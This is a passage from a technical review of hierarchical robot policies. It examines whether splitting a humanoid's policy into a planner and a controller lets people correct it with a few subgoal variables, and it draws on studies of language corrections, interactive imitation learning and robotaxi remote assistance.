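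The software solves for the joints in stages because the equations for all 60 are hard to solve reliably at once. So the number of joints makes the conversion harder, not the demonstration, and software can repeat the conversion for every recording.

People recorded 4.8 to 7.2 times as many demonstrations in a given time as they did by teleoperation. After training on the converted recordings, the robot could pour water, pack a bag, twist off a cap and place a ring without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. If the same ratio applied to the 20,854 hours in *EgoScale*, teleoperating the same activities would take 100,000 to 150,000 hours, or 50 to 75 years for one full-time operator. Most laboratories could not hire enough operators for that, although a company could.

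Human recordings have also made very large datasets possible. Pei cites press reports of companies with 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices, and of about ten million episodes that people recorded at home with gloves. More human data does not always give better results, however. In one comparison that Pei describes, 10,000 hours of glove data were more useful than two million hours of web video when the subsequent training was identical. In another, a dataset with a five-to-one ratio of human to robot data gave worse results than one with a two-to-one ratio.

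Robot data therefore remains useful, even in small amounts. Zheng and colleagues added a training stage that used 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings, showing similar tasks in matching scenes. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, averaging 88%. Without either this stage or the large collection of human video, it failed.

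More video of skilled people won't necessarily teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes. Video of someone wiping a whiteboard also shows where the eraser goes but not how hard the hand presses it.

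## Dividing a policy into a planner and a controller

Recording people makes full-body commands easier to collect, but anyone who corrects the finished policy's actions still has to supply such commands. The proposal avoids this by splitting the policy into a planner and a controller, so that a person can correct a few variables while software controls the joints. This assumes that a few variables are enough for deciding what to do (Premise 4).

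### The two levels

In symbols, a flat policy is a single rule, π(a | s), and a hierarchical policy has two:

planner: μ(g | s)

controller: π(a | s, g)

Here g is the subgoal, and has nothing to do with the on–off switch g in HG-DAgger's formula. The robot runs the two rules in a loop:

1. The planner observes the situation and chooses a subgoal g.
2. The controller observes the situation and g, and issues a full command. It does this many times a second.
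3. When a stopping rule applies, the loop returns to step 1.

In the whiteboard example, g might be the three coordinates of the eraser's next position, while a is the 50 joint commands. If g were itself a 50-number command, the planner could specify any behaviour, but a person would still have 50 numbers to correct. With a smaller g, the planner can't specify some behaviours, and premise 4 amounts to the claim that the task doesn't need them.

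A supervisor also has to understand g. Stanford's lecture slides *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* point out that training both levels together and letting the network learn its own g produces a flat policy. The slides also describe a design without a separate planner, in which one network writes out a subgoal before each action. People could supervise those subgoals too, but such a network may be too slow for a robot that needs 50 commands a second. According to the slides, nobody has conclusively compared the two designs.

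### Actions that last

The standard formal account of step 3 comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an *option* as a course of action that can last for many steps. It has three parts:

- the set of states in which it can start;
- a policy that picks the actions while it runs;
- a stopping rule β(s), which gives the probability that it ends on reaching state s.

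For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always ends after one step.

Choosing among options is easier than choosing every action, but it can rule out the best behaviour. In a simulation by Sutton and colleagues, a traveller had to cross an area with seven landmarks and had one option for going straight to each. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, compared with 425 for the best route overall. When the traveller could drop an option partway whenever another looked better, it cut the corners and took 474 steps.

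They also prove that this kind of interruption never lowers the expected score compared with always finishing, and raises it if there is any chance that a switch will occur. The agent switches whenever V(s), the expected score from choosing again now, is larger than Q(s, o), the expected score from finishing option o before choosing again. The proof assumes that these values are known, whereas a person watching a robot has to estimate them by eye. Still, the result is a good reason to let a supervisor move the eraser's target before the robot has reached the old one.

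Interrupting an option doesn't help if none of the options is suitable. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors that encounters a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A policy choosing individual actions could produce that movement, but the fixed skill can't. Designers can let the planner choose individual actions as well as options, but on a humanoid each individual action is again a 50-number command.

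The stopping rule can also fail. If the planner waits until the controller has achieved the subgoal, the system has to detect when that has happened, and an error can leave the robot permanently stuck. A simpler rule is for the planner to choose again after a fixed number of steps. A wrong subgoal then lasts only until the next choice, but the planner has to run more often.

### Five forms of subgoal

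Designers have given g several forms, and each leaves out something a supervisor might want to change:

| Form of g | At the whiteboard | What the supervisor can't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Skill label | "Wipe" | Where to wipe |
| Target state | The eraser's next position | The route, or how hard to press |
| Sentence | "Wipe the top left corner" | Exact positions, or anything the controller hasn't learned words for |
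| Path | The eraser's positions over the next two seconds | How hard to press |
| Velocity command | Step left slowly and lower the torso | Anything the arms or hands do |

Skill labels are the most compact form of instruction from a planner to a controller. *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* describes *DexSkills*, a system that divides the work of a robot hand into 20 basic skills, so picking one takes just over four bits. After training, the robot can learn a new long task from one demonstration if the task is a sequence of those skills. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow and correct a robot at this level, for example when it decides to "reach the stairs", but would find the forces at its joints very hard to interpret.

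Humanoid designers more often use targets, velocities and paths. In *HiWET* (2026), the planner sends the controller a velocity for the robot's base and targets for its hands, and the controller outputs a target for every joint. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) uses a command of four numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, turning speed and torso height. A learned controller turns these into leg movements, but the arms, hands and torso still need a command for each joint. If 12 of the whiteboard robot's 50 joints were in its legs, these four numbers would replace 12, cutting the full command from 50 numbers to 42.

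According to *M3imic* (2026), hierarchical control has become the dominant design for humanoids, with slow perception and planning above fast balance control. This supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because such a split helps a robot stay upright even if the planner's output is as large as a flat policy's. In *TWIST2* (2025), the planner's command contains six numbers for the body's speed, height and tilt, plus a position for every joint, which would make 56 numbers for a robot with 50 joints. During data collection, a person takes the planner's place by teleoperating the whole body, so supervising this planner is no easier than supervising a flat policy.

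The planner in *DiPLO* (2026) also produces a detailed path, one that a person could hardly draw by hand. It generates a short stretch of motion for the robot's whole body and the object the robot is handling. The controller follows that motion, and the planner then plans again from the motion the robot actually made.

*HITCH* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a level. A vision-language model gives commands for individual body parts, a planner expands them into a whole-body motion, and a controller carries out that motion. A supervisor could then correct the short commands and let the planner expand them.

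Properties of g other than its size also matter. The Stanford slides recommend that similar behaviours have similar subgoals, and that subgoals not be too hard for the planner to choose or for the controller to carry out. *Learning Expressive and Compositional Motion Representation via Spectral Skills* (2026) notes that such commands tend to be easier for planners to predict because they have a meaningful structure and change slowly.

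### Where the saving comes from

Suppose that the whiteboard planner sends a new three-number target every two seconds. Over a minute, that makes 30 targets and 90 numbers, compared with 90,000 joint commands. The thousandfold saving has two parts:

90,000 / 90 = (50 / 3) × (1,800 / 30) ≈ 17 × 60.

Having fewer dimensions reduces the count about 17-fold, and deciding less often reduces it 60-fold, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on how many joints the robot has. Cai and colleagues' simulated car, for example, has two controls, which together take 1,200 numbers a minute. Sending the car a two-number position every two seconds would take 60 numbers a minute, a 20-fold reduction that comes entirely from deciding less often.

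This also means that g can grow and the proposal will still be small. If the target included the eraser's orientation and pressure as well as its position, it would have seven numbers. The planner would then send 210 numbers a minute, still over 400 times fewer than the joint commands.

Deciding less often helps the supervisor only if each decision stays small. Hu and colleagues' flat policy makes as few as 72 decisions a minute, but each contains 25 commands of 50 numbers, so the total is still 90,000 numbers a minute. A supervisor who chose every target, at 15 bits each, would have to produce 7.5 bits per second, a little below Zheng and Meister's estimate of what people can manage.

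The drawback is a slower response. If the eraser starts to slip just after the planner has chosen a target, the controller issues up to 60 commands before the planner runs again. Either the controller has to handle the slip by itself or the supervisor has to interrupt.

### What the controller learns from

The controller still has to learn to produce all 90,000 numbers. If it learns from demonstrations, people have to record full commands and divide the recordings into segments labelled with subgoals. Premise 3 then applies to the controller instead of the whole policy.

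Many humanoid controllers instead learn by reinforcement learning in simulation. The controller in *Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning* (2025) learns to follow commands for speed, hand position and body height. Another common method starts from motion-capture recordings of people. Software retargets the recorded movements to the robot's body, and the controller receives a reward in simulation for following them closely. People supply the movements but don't have to specify the joint commands, and the same controller can then serve many tasks.

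It is less clear which subgoals the controller should practise. Ideally, it would practise the ones the planner is going to send, but the planner doesn't exist yet, and its training depends on what the controller can do. The Stanford slides recommend training the two separately and then adapting at least one to the other's weaknesses. In *HITCH*, for example, the controller also trains on motions that the planner has generated. Human corrections complicate this further, because a supervisor may choose a target that the planner never would, and the controller may not be able to reach it.

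### Checking the plan before the actions

If people do have to teach both levels, they can avoid labelling everything. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a version of DAgger in which the expert looks at the plan first. It starts from demonstrations that include both subgoals and actions. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner attempts the whole task.
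2. The expert checks the result. If the learner succeeded, the expert has nothing to label.
3. If the learner failed, the expert gives the correct subgoal for each point at which the planner made a choice.
4. The expert goes through the learner's subgoals in order, for as long as they match the correct ones, and checks whether the controller achieved each.
5. On reaching a correct subgoal that the controller failed to achieve, the expert labels the right action at every step of that stretch.
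6. Both levels retrain on all the data so far.

Suppose the whiteboard robot walks to the board, picks up the eraser, and then starts wiping a clean patch. The expert corrects the third subgoal and labels no joint commands, since the robot shouldn't have been wiping there. If the robot had chosen the right patch but dropped the eraser on the way, the expert would label the actions for that stretch only.

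To estimate the saving, write N for the number of subgoals in an attempt and L for the number of steps spent on each. Assume that labelling costs one unit per subgoal or action, and that checking whether the controller achieved a subgoal also costs one unit. Ordinary DAgger needs N × L action labels for each failed attempt. Compared with that, the cost of the hierarchical method is at most

(N + N + L) / (N × L),

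for N subgoal labels, N checks and one stretch of L action labels. With 30 subgoals and 60 steps for each, this is 120 / 1,800, or one fifteenth. No other way of dividing 1,800 steps would save more under these assumptions.

The proof uses a learner that keeps every candidate policy consistent with the labels so far and follows their majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so a planner with |M| candidates makes at most log₂|M| mistakes. The proof requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. The ratio compares upper bounds on the expert's effort under the two methods, not the actual effort, and it omits the check in step 2, which both methods need after every attempt.

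Le and colleagues count steps and ignore how many numbers each label contains. Suppose instead that a subgoal label costs 3, an action label costs 50 and a check still costs 1. A failed attempt at the whiteboard then costs

90 + 30 + 3,000 = 3,120

instead of 90,000, about 29 times less. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for joint commands. If the controller learned without the expert's help, the cost would fall to 120, or 750 times less. On a humanoid, most of the saving therefore depends on having a controller that nobody needs to correct joint by joint.

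Le and colleagues first tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms, where touching lava ended the attempt. The planner chose a neighbouring room to enter, or the target if it was in the current room, and the controller moved one square at a time. In fewer than 1,000 attempts, the success rate approached 100% on mazes not in the training data. The method needed only a fraction of the action labels that flat DAgger needed. The expert gave most of these early in training and later labelled mainly subgoals. The expert was a program that computed the best route, so its labels had none of the mistakes or delays that a person would introduce.

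In another version, the controller received no action labels and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for going through the right door. This version needed more subgoal labels because the controller learned more slowly and the expert had to return to step 3 after every failed attempt.

The researchers also tried this version on the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to reach the bottom of a staircase, fetch a key, return to the stairs and open a door, which takes more than 200 actions. A person needed to list these four subgoals only once and mark a small box on the screen for each. Software then supplied the subgoal labels, treating a subgoal as achieved when at least 30% of the pixels in its box had changed.

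Within four million frames, 81 of 100 runs learned the first three subgoals, but almost half failed to learn the fourth, which takes the longest. Hierarchical reinforcement learning without an expert never learned to fetch the key, even when it only had to learn the first two subgoals. Le and colleagues point out that the person has to understand the game but doesn't have to be able to play it. Four labels were enough to specify the plan, as premise 4 requires, although the controller had only eight possible actions at each step.

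### Corrections that arrive late

The expert in these experiments labels an attempt after it is over. A person who intervenes while the system is running reacts late, so the training data contain the wrong action for the moments before the takeover. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, use subgoals to reduce this problem in a driving simulator.

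The planner predicts a subgoal, the situation the car should be in k steps from now, and the controller chooses the steering and braking to get there. If the car leaves its lane and the person corrects it late, the steering just before the takeover is wrong, but a second or so later the car is back on the road. Training therefore treats the situation the car reached k steps later as the correct subgoal for the earlier moment.

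If k is small, the car hasn't yet recovered, and the policy behaves much like a flat one. If k is large, the controller can't learn how to reach the subgoal. Bi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 15, at four steps a second, and found that 5 worked best, which is 1.25 seconds ahead. The planner makes a new prediction at every step, so this result doesn't show how often a planner should decide, only how far ahead it should aim.

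A second remedy, *backtracking*, changes the recorded actions. The software goes back to the last moment when the car was presumably still driving correctly and replaces the actions after it with a gradual change towards the person's correction. If the steering was 0 four steps before the takeover and the person then steered to −0.4, even spacing gives the three steps in between the labels −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. This works only if the software goes back by about the length of the person's delay in taking over.

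The car first learned from 30 minutes of recorded driving, then practised in rounds of 15 minutes among 80 other vehicles. Subgoals and backtracking each increased the time and distance it could drive without intervention, and using both increased them most. Using both also required the least new data in each round, because people had to intervene less often.

However, the person in these tests corrected only the steering and braking. They couldn't have corrected the subgoals, which were lists of numbers that the network had learned to use to describe camera images. The experiment is evidence that action-level interventions can be more useful with a planner, but it doesn't test whether people can intervene through the planner. Bi and colleagues also tested a small real truck, but with backtracking and no planner.

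### Corrections in sentences

People can read and replace a subgoal if it is written as a sentence. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language*, tested this in a simple grid world, where the learner had to find a key, unlock a door of the same colour and reach the exit. Their planner observes the grid and generates an instruction such as "open the yellow door". The controller has ten steps to carry it out, and then the planner generates another.

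The two levels learned separately. The controller learned by reinforcement learning, with a random instruction in each attempt and a reward for completing it. The planner learned from demonstrations that paired each situation with an instruction. A program produced these, using a small fixed set of phrases. The researchers then measured how often the system finished the task alone, and how many instructions a person had to correct when supervising it. Each figure is an average over 50 runs:

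| Planner's demonstrations | Four rooms: finished alone | Four rooms: corrections per attempt | Six rooms: finished alone | Six rooms: corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 5.9 | 15% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 55% | 4.85 | 30% | 6.1 |
| 500 | 90% | 1.05 | 75% | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.26 |

The four-room task has only four subtasks, so a person who gave 5.9 corrections was doing much of the planning. With 1,000 demonstrations, the same person needed to correct only one instruction every two attempts. A few sentences could therefore make up for a poorly trained planner, as long as the controller understood them.

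Flat reinforcement learning finished at most 70% of the four-room tasks and 53% of the six-room tasks, despite somewhat longer training. But it had no demonstrations and never practised the subtasks separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a planner. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested several explanations for the success of hierarchical learners. They got similar performance from simpler methods that explore in a comparable way, and they attribute most of the benefit of hierarchy to better exploration, which doesn't help a supervisor once training is over.

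The grid world has seven possible actions, and Prakash and colleagues leave high-dimensional and continuous action spaces to future work. The other two studies did not test high-dimensional action spaces either. Le and colleagues' controllers chose among four or eight actions, and Bi and colleagues' controlled a steering angle and a brake. All three studies therefore support premise 4 for tasks with simple actions. More recent trials have tested corrections on real robots, given as instructions, subgoals or paths.

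### What a hand needs to be told

A robot hand can fail even when the planner has chosen the right place and the right object. For example, it may hold an eraser too loosely, or keep it just off the board. The survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* therefore recommends letting people give feedback on grasp types, contact modes and task phases, as well as on low-level actions. It lists this feedback, and interfaces that make it easy to give, among the things research on dexterous hands still needs.

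At the whiteboard, the grasp type might be a pinch at the eraser's edges or a flat hold under the palm. The contact mode might be "off the board", "resting" or "sliding", and the phase might be "reaching", "wiping" or "putting away". A supervisor who sees the eraser passing a centimetre in front of the board could change the contact mode to "sliding" and leave the target where it is.

These labels would add little to the planner's output. Choosing among eight grasps, four contact modes and four phases takes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits, compared with 15 bits for the three coordinates, and most of the labels would rarely change. The planner would still have to output pressure as a separate number, and the controller would have to learn to respond to it.

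## Corrections by instruction, subgoal or path

A planner's variables are useful to a supervisor only if the supervisor can recognise a bad value and supply a better one in time (premise 5). Testing this requires a person to change a robot's instructions while it works. Several groups have run such trials since 2024, mostly with spoken or typed corrections.

### Talking over the planner

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, worked with a robot that has two arms and takes 14 numbers per command, 50 times a second. Their training loop applies HG-DAgger to sentences instead of motor commands:

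1. Operators say what they are about to do, such as "pick up the sponge", and then do it by remote control. From these recordings, a controller learns to turn camera images and an instruction into joint commands, and a planner learns to choose the instruction.
2. The robot works alone. Every four seconds, the planner takes in recent camera images and picks one of the recorded instructions.
3. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then, for example, "move to the left". This sentence replaces the planner's instruction, and the controller carries it out.
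4. The software saves the sentence together with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for their reaction time.
5. The planner trains on the original recordings and the new sentences. The controller stays as it was, and the loop returns to step 2.

The controller issues 200 commands, or 2,800 numbers, in four seconds. The recordings for one task, packing three objects into a small plastic bag, contained 1,054 different instructions. Choosing one takes about 10 bits, so giving an instruction every four seconds takes about 2.5 bits per second, which people can easily manage.

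Spoken corrections raised the success rate at packing the bag by 25 to 50 percentage points, depending on the number of objects. After three rounds of training the planner, the robot kept gains of 20 to 45 points without live corrections. For scooping trail mix into a bag, the gains were 30 to 45 points with live corrections and 15 to 20 without. Each figure is based on 20 trials. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics. Their spoken data for the bag task contained only about 2,000 labelled segments, compared with 41,500 in the original recordings.

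Those original recordings took a lot of work that is easy to overlook. The controller has to learn what an instruction such as "move to the left" means, so the operators watched early versions of the robot, noted the instructions they wanted to give, and recorded the matching movements by remote control. Bag packing took 1,170 recordings in all. People could then correct the robot without supplying 14 numbers at a time, but they had already done so at length while preparing it.

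### Typed directions and remote control

In *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the person names a direction of movement instead of a step of the task. One large model predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward", then predicts the action from the phrase, the task and the camera image. Software wrote more than 2,500 of these phrases by taking the nine numbers that describe the robot's movement, dropping the small ones, and putting the rest into words in order of size.

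To correct the robot, a person presses a key, then types another phrase or uses a shortcut. The model interprets the phrase in context, so "move arm left" brings a packet over a bowl in one scene and fits a lid onto a jar in another. Later training uses the corrections only for phrase prediction. With 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, success rose from 40% to 63%.

Belkhale and colleagues also made the only direct comparison with remote control in these trials. People used virtual-reality equipment to correct RT-2, a similar model that does not predict phrases, again for 30 episodes per task. After training on those corrections, its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the remote-controlled movements differed too much from the data the model had learned from. When someone types a phrase, the robot's own policy still produces the movement. A further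 test supports this explanation. RT-H gained 23 points when it trained only on the typed phrases, but only 9 when it also trained on the movements made during those corrections.

The comparison is still weak evidence that corrections in words train a model better than corrections by remote control. The two models started from different success rates, each had only one round of corrections, and the same number of episodes may have taken different amounts of time or effort. Remote-controlled corrections can also work well with better equipment, as they did on Li and colleagues' robot with 56 degrees of freedom.

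RT-H is also only partly hierarchical in the proposal's sense. A phrase is much simpler than nine numbers, but the model predicts a new phrase at every step, so its planning part runs as often as its controlling part. The person doesn't have to enter a phrase at every step, because a typed phrase can stay in force until they change it.

### Remarks that need interpreting

People often object to what a robot is doing without naming a movement. Someone might say "That's not trash" when a robot clearing a table picks up the wrong thing, but a controller trained on commands like "pick up the cup" cannot use the remark. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the person's sentence goes straight to the controller. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) sends it to the planner instead, which combines it with the camera images and produces a simple command. The planner runs once a second, and also as soon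 as someone speaks or types.

The researchers trained their planner on invented user remarks. They divided recordings of the robot into skills lasting one to three seconds, such as "pick up the lettuce". They gave each skill and its images to a vision-language model, which generated a remark a user might have made beforehand, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planner then learned to choose the skill based on the remark. It did not learn from the live remarks in the tests, so the method makes a robot easier to correct without reducing the number of corrections it needs.

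The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with one-armed and two-armed robots. A flat policy trained on the same invented remarks as the hierarchical version often went back to clearing everything off the table after being told to take only some of the items. An evaluator who did not know which system was running judged that the hierarchical version followed such changes better.

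The researchers also had an expert type every command in place of the planner. The controller then carried out the tasks almost flawlessly, so most of the robot's failures had come from choosing the wrong step. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the controller was the weaker part. Even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect and did only slightly better than with the retrained planner. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. One of the objects in the bag-packing task fitted through the opening with about two millimetres to spare, while a robot making a sandwich can misplace a slice of cheese and still succeed.

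A planner can also be a computer program. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes code that calls ready-made tools for finding objects, choosing a grasp and moving a single arm. When an attempt fails, a person says what went wrong, for example that the grasp was too high. The language model then rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a note or a piece of code, which it reads before writing any later program.

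After at most five corrected attempts per task, the resulting programs succeeded in an average of 81% of trials across eight tasks. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead of a person, the average was 38%. Six participants also taught the robot to stand a cup on a table and then a box on a shelf. With the lessons from the cup, the system's requests for help with the box fell from 4.67 per trial to 0.83, and three of the six participants did not have to correct it at all. The two tasks were deliberately similar, so this result is little evidence of how well lessons transfer to less similar tasks.

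### What words could not repair

The simplest limit is that the controller may not carry out an instruction accurately. Belkhale and colleagues describe an operator who types "move arm left" to bring the hand over a bowl, but the arm overshoots. The operator can type "move arm right" and try again, but this is frustrating and can take longer than remote control. Such failures were rare on familiar tasks and more likely on unfamiliar ones, where a robot most needs correcting.

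Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, looked at failures more systematically. They ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the instructions that led to failure into four groups:

| Failure | Share of failing instructions, by model |
|---|---|
| Misread a reference such as "the middle bowl" | 47% and 50% |
| Picked the wrong object despite a direct name | 25% and 22% |
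| Reached the right target but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% and 22% |
| Finished the first step and abandoned the second | 5% and 7% |

The researchers' own method can repair only the third group. A person watches one failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". Software converts this into a small downward movement and adds it to the policy's seven-number actions during that second of every later attempt. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 trials. One sentence for each failing set of trials, written in 40 to 80 seconds, raised this to 30 of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30, because the robot never got past the first step.

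A fixed correction can also cause failures. In a simulated task with a microwave, the added movement fixed five of the nine attempts that would have failed without it, but caused eight of the 41 that would have succeeded to fail.

The sentences in this study are action-level interventions because they change the movement but not the plan. An extra downward movement cannot express "the other bowl", but Hi Robot's planner accepts that kind of remark. However, a planner that passes on only the names of objects cannot pass on "a little lower". Over 70% of the failing instructions lacked the right target or plan, which is encouraging for plan-level correction, though Kwon and colleagues did not test whether a planner would have fixed them.

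The researchers tested whether a person was needed by having GPT-5 mini, a small model, watch the same videos and write the same kind of correction. None of its corrections rescued a failed attempt. The researchers think people contributed a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. They doubt a stronger model would help much, since GPT-6 Astra also misjudged heights and timing when it controlled a robot directly in another study.

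Words can also be too vague about movement, while a movement on its own doesn't reveal which part of it mattered. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, ask for both:

1. A person takes over by remote control, fixes the problem, and describes the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".
2. A vision-language model writes a short program that measures how badly the robot is violating this rule. The program includes a gate, which is 1 in situations where the rule applies and 0 elsewhere.
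3. Software checks the program against the recording. The score must be worse before the takeover than during the correction, or the model has to revise the program.
4. When the rule is next in danger of being broken, the robot's unchanged policy proposes several movements. The software predicts the result of each and picks the one with the lowest cost.

The cost has the form

gate · (violation + λ · lack of progress on the task),

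where λ sets how much progress matters. With eight corrections, a simulated robot put a mug in a coffee machine in 84% of test scenes. A version of HG-DAgger reached 28%, though the paper's text gives that figure for the same number of corrections and a caption gives it for three times as many. On real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61% of the stages on average, compared with 35% for the next-best method.

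These results suggest that much of the value of a correction lies in the reason for it, which HG-DAgger does not use. But the person still has to operate the arm, and the programs can represent only positions, not contact force. A supervisor could therefore teach the whiteboard robot to keep the eraser level but not to press harder.

### Showing the planner where the hand should go

A subgoal can be a position instead of a sentence, and a person can demonstrate positions without touching a robot. In *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026), the planner predicts where the gripper should be at the end of the current phase, such as the moment it closes on an object. The controller moves the gripper there by producing an action of ten numbers 15 times a second. The planner can learn from videos of people because a hand and a gripper can reach for the same place, while the controller learns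 only from recordings of the robot.

This tests whether people can supply useful subgoals, although they teach the planner in advance rather than intervene live. The robot had learned to fold shirts and baby onesies, but not towels. After the planner trained on 50 videos of people folding towels, the robot succeeded in 37% of trials. In a separate test, training the planner on 25 recordings of the robot folding towels raised success from 40% to 90%, with no change to the controller, which had never trained on towels. The controller could therefore fold a towel when it received the right subgoals, and the planner had trouble applying what it had learned from human hands to images of a robot.

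Separating the two levels also helped without any human video. The hierarchical policy folded a onesie completely in 80% of trials, compared with 10% for a flat policy. Some of that gain came from a better vision network in the planner. With a small network trained from scratch, the hierarchical policy reached 50%, compared with 20% for the flat policy in the same ten-trial test.

None of this came from having fewer dimensions. The planner describes the gripper by four points in space, which takes 12 numbers, while an action takes only 10. Its subgoals are easier to supply because a task has only a few of them, so a person marks the end of each phase in a video instead of labeling every frame.

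For the robot's own recordings, software finds those moments by looking for the gripper opening or closing. Krishna and colleagues point out that this may not work for continuous actions such as stirring. Wiping has the same problem because the whiteboard robot holds the eraser throughout, so the rule would mark only when it picks up the eraser and when it puts it down.

### Dividing the body instead of the time

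Designers also call a policy hierarchical when it handles parts of the body separately. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with two arms. Its action space has 17 dimensions, of which the tasks used 10 or 15. A fixed, pretrained policy proposes each command, and a small network then adjusts the movement of the wheels. A second network uses that adjustment as an input when it adjusts the arms, because the position of the base determines what the arms can reach.

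Both networks act at every step, ten times a second, so neither is a planner in the proposal's sense. When the operator sees a failure coming, they still take over with a virtual-reality headset and control the base and arms together. These interventions made up less than 20% of the training data and fell to between 0 and 3% by the end.

With 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task, average success on three tasks rose from 39% to 75%. Imitating the corrections as HG-DAgger does cut it to 7%. On two of the tasks, the researchers added the parts of their method one at a time:

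| What adjusts the fixed policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| One network for the whole body | 50% |
| Separate networks for base and arms | 80% |
| The same, with the base's adjustment passed to the arms | 85% |
| The same, with extra training to value human corrections | 92.5% |

Splitting the body brought much the largest gain. The same operator supervised every version under the same rules, without knowing which one was running, so extra human help probably does not explain the gain. Gong and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning, which works better when errors in the arm's movements do not disturb what the base is learning. This is good evidence that dividing a large action space helps a robot learn. It does not bear on premise 5, because the operator never corrected anything smaller than a full command.

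An older method reduces what the person has to specify without adding a planner or retraining. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) starts from a trained neural network that controls, for example, a simulated legged robot. The researchers looked for units in the network whose activity varied with some feature of the movement, such as turning speed. A person could then make the robot turn by activating the matching unit, while the rest of the network kept controlling the legs. The person still has to steer from moment to moment, and can only steer in ways the network has already learned.

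### Helping a car that drives itself

Robotaxi companies already use plan-level intervention on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, explained in 2024 that a car in an ambiguous situation can send a question to a remote worker, who sees its camera images and might answer that a lane is closed. In the hardest cases, the worker proposes a path. The car's software treats both the answer and the path as advice it can reject, and it does all of the steering and braking.

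A car has only two controls, so a remote worker could in principle drive it directly. Proposing a path instead saves effort only because the worker decides less often, as with Cai and colleagues' simulated car. The worker also doesn't have to react quickly, and a short connection delay matters much less when proposing a path than when steering.

A robotaxi can usually wait for a human's answer, but a humanoid that is losing its balance can't. Robotaxis are therefore a good precedent for correcting where a humanoid goes and what it does next, but a poor one for correcting how it moves.

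### How the two kinds of intervention compare

The robot trials differ in what people supplied, what learned from it, and whether anyone tried correcting actions directly:

| Trial | What the person supplies | What changes afterwards | Robot | Comparison with action-level correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Hu and colleagues | Spoken instructions | Planner | Two arms, 14 numbers | None |
| Belkhale and colleagues | Typed directions | Prediction of phrases | One arm on a base, 9 numbers | Same number of episodes, different starting policies |
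| Shi, Ichter and colleagues | Spoken or typed remarks | Nothing | One or two arms | None |
| Chen and colleagues | A comment after a failure | Program and saved lessons | One arm | None |
| Kwon and colleagues | One sentence, reused | A fixed addition to the action | One arm, 7 numbers | None |
| Bahety and colleagues | Remote control and a description | A program that scores movements | One arm | Same kind of takeover, used differently |
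| Krishna and colleagues | Videos of people | Planner | One arm, 10 numbers | None |
| Gong and colleagues | Full commands | Adjustments to base and arms | Base and one or two arms, 10 or 15 numbers | Every correction is action-level |

None of the eight compares plan-level with action-level intervention at equal human effort. Belkhale and colleagues come closest, but they counted episodes rather than the operators' time. Bahety and colleagues compared two ways of learning from a takeover, so the person had to take over in both. A fair test would start both kinds of supervision from the same policy, give each supervisor the same number of minutes, and count the hours spent training the controller to follow instructions. It would also need a robot with more action dimensions. Among the systems corrected by speech or typing, the largest reported command had 14 numbers, compared with 50 for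 the humanoid in *ROVE*.

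## Whether the controller does what the plan means

Belkhale and colleagues' operator typed the right instruction, "move arm left", but the arm overshot the bowl. Premises 4 and 5 held, because a few words were enough to express the correction and the person supplied them. Premise 6, that the controller carries out the planner's choices acceptably, failed. A small tracking error isn't enough to satisfy premise 6, because a controller can put the hand exactly where the planner wanted it and still knock over a glass with the elbow on the way.

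### Targets out of reach

A subgoal is *infeasible* if the controller can't achieve it from the robot's current situation. The whiteboard planner might choose a point above the robot's reach, or one that takes five seconds to reach when the robot has only two. The three coordinates alone don't show that the point is infeasible.

Infeasible subgoals do more damage while the controller is still learning. Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, describe a common way of training a controller by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives

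−1 if ‖s − g‖ > ε, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the state, g the subgoal and ε the allowed error. If g is out of reach, every attempt gets the same score however close it came, so the controller has no way to tell better attempts from worse ones, and its learning stalls.

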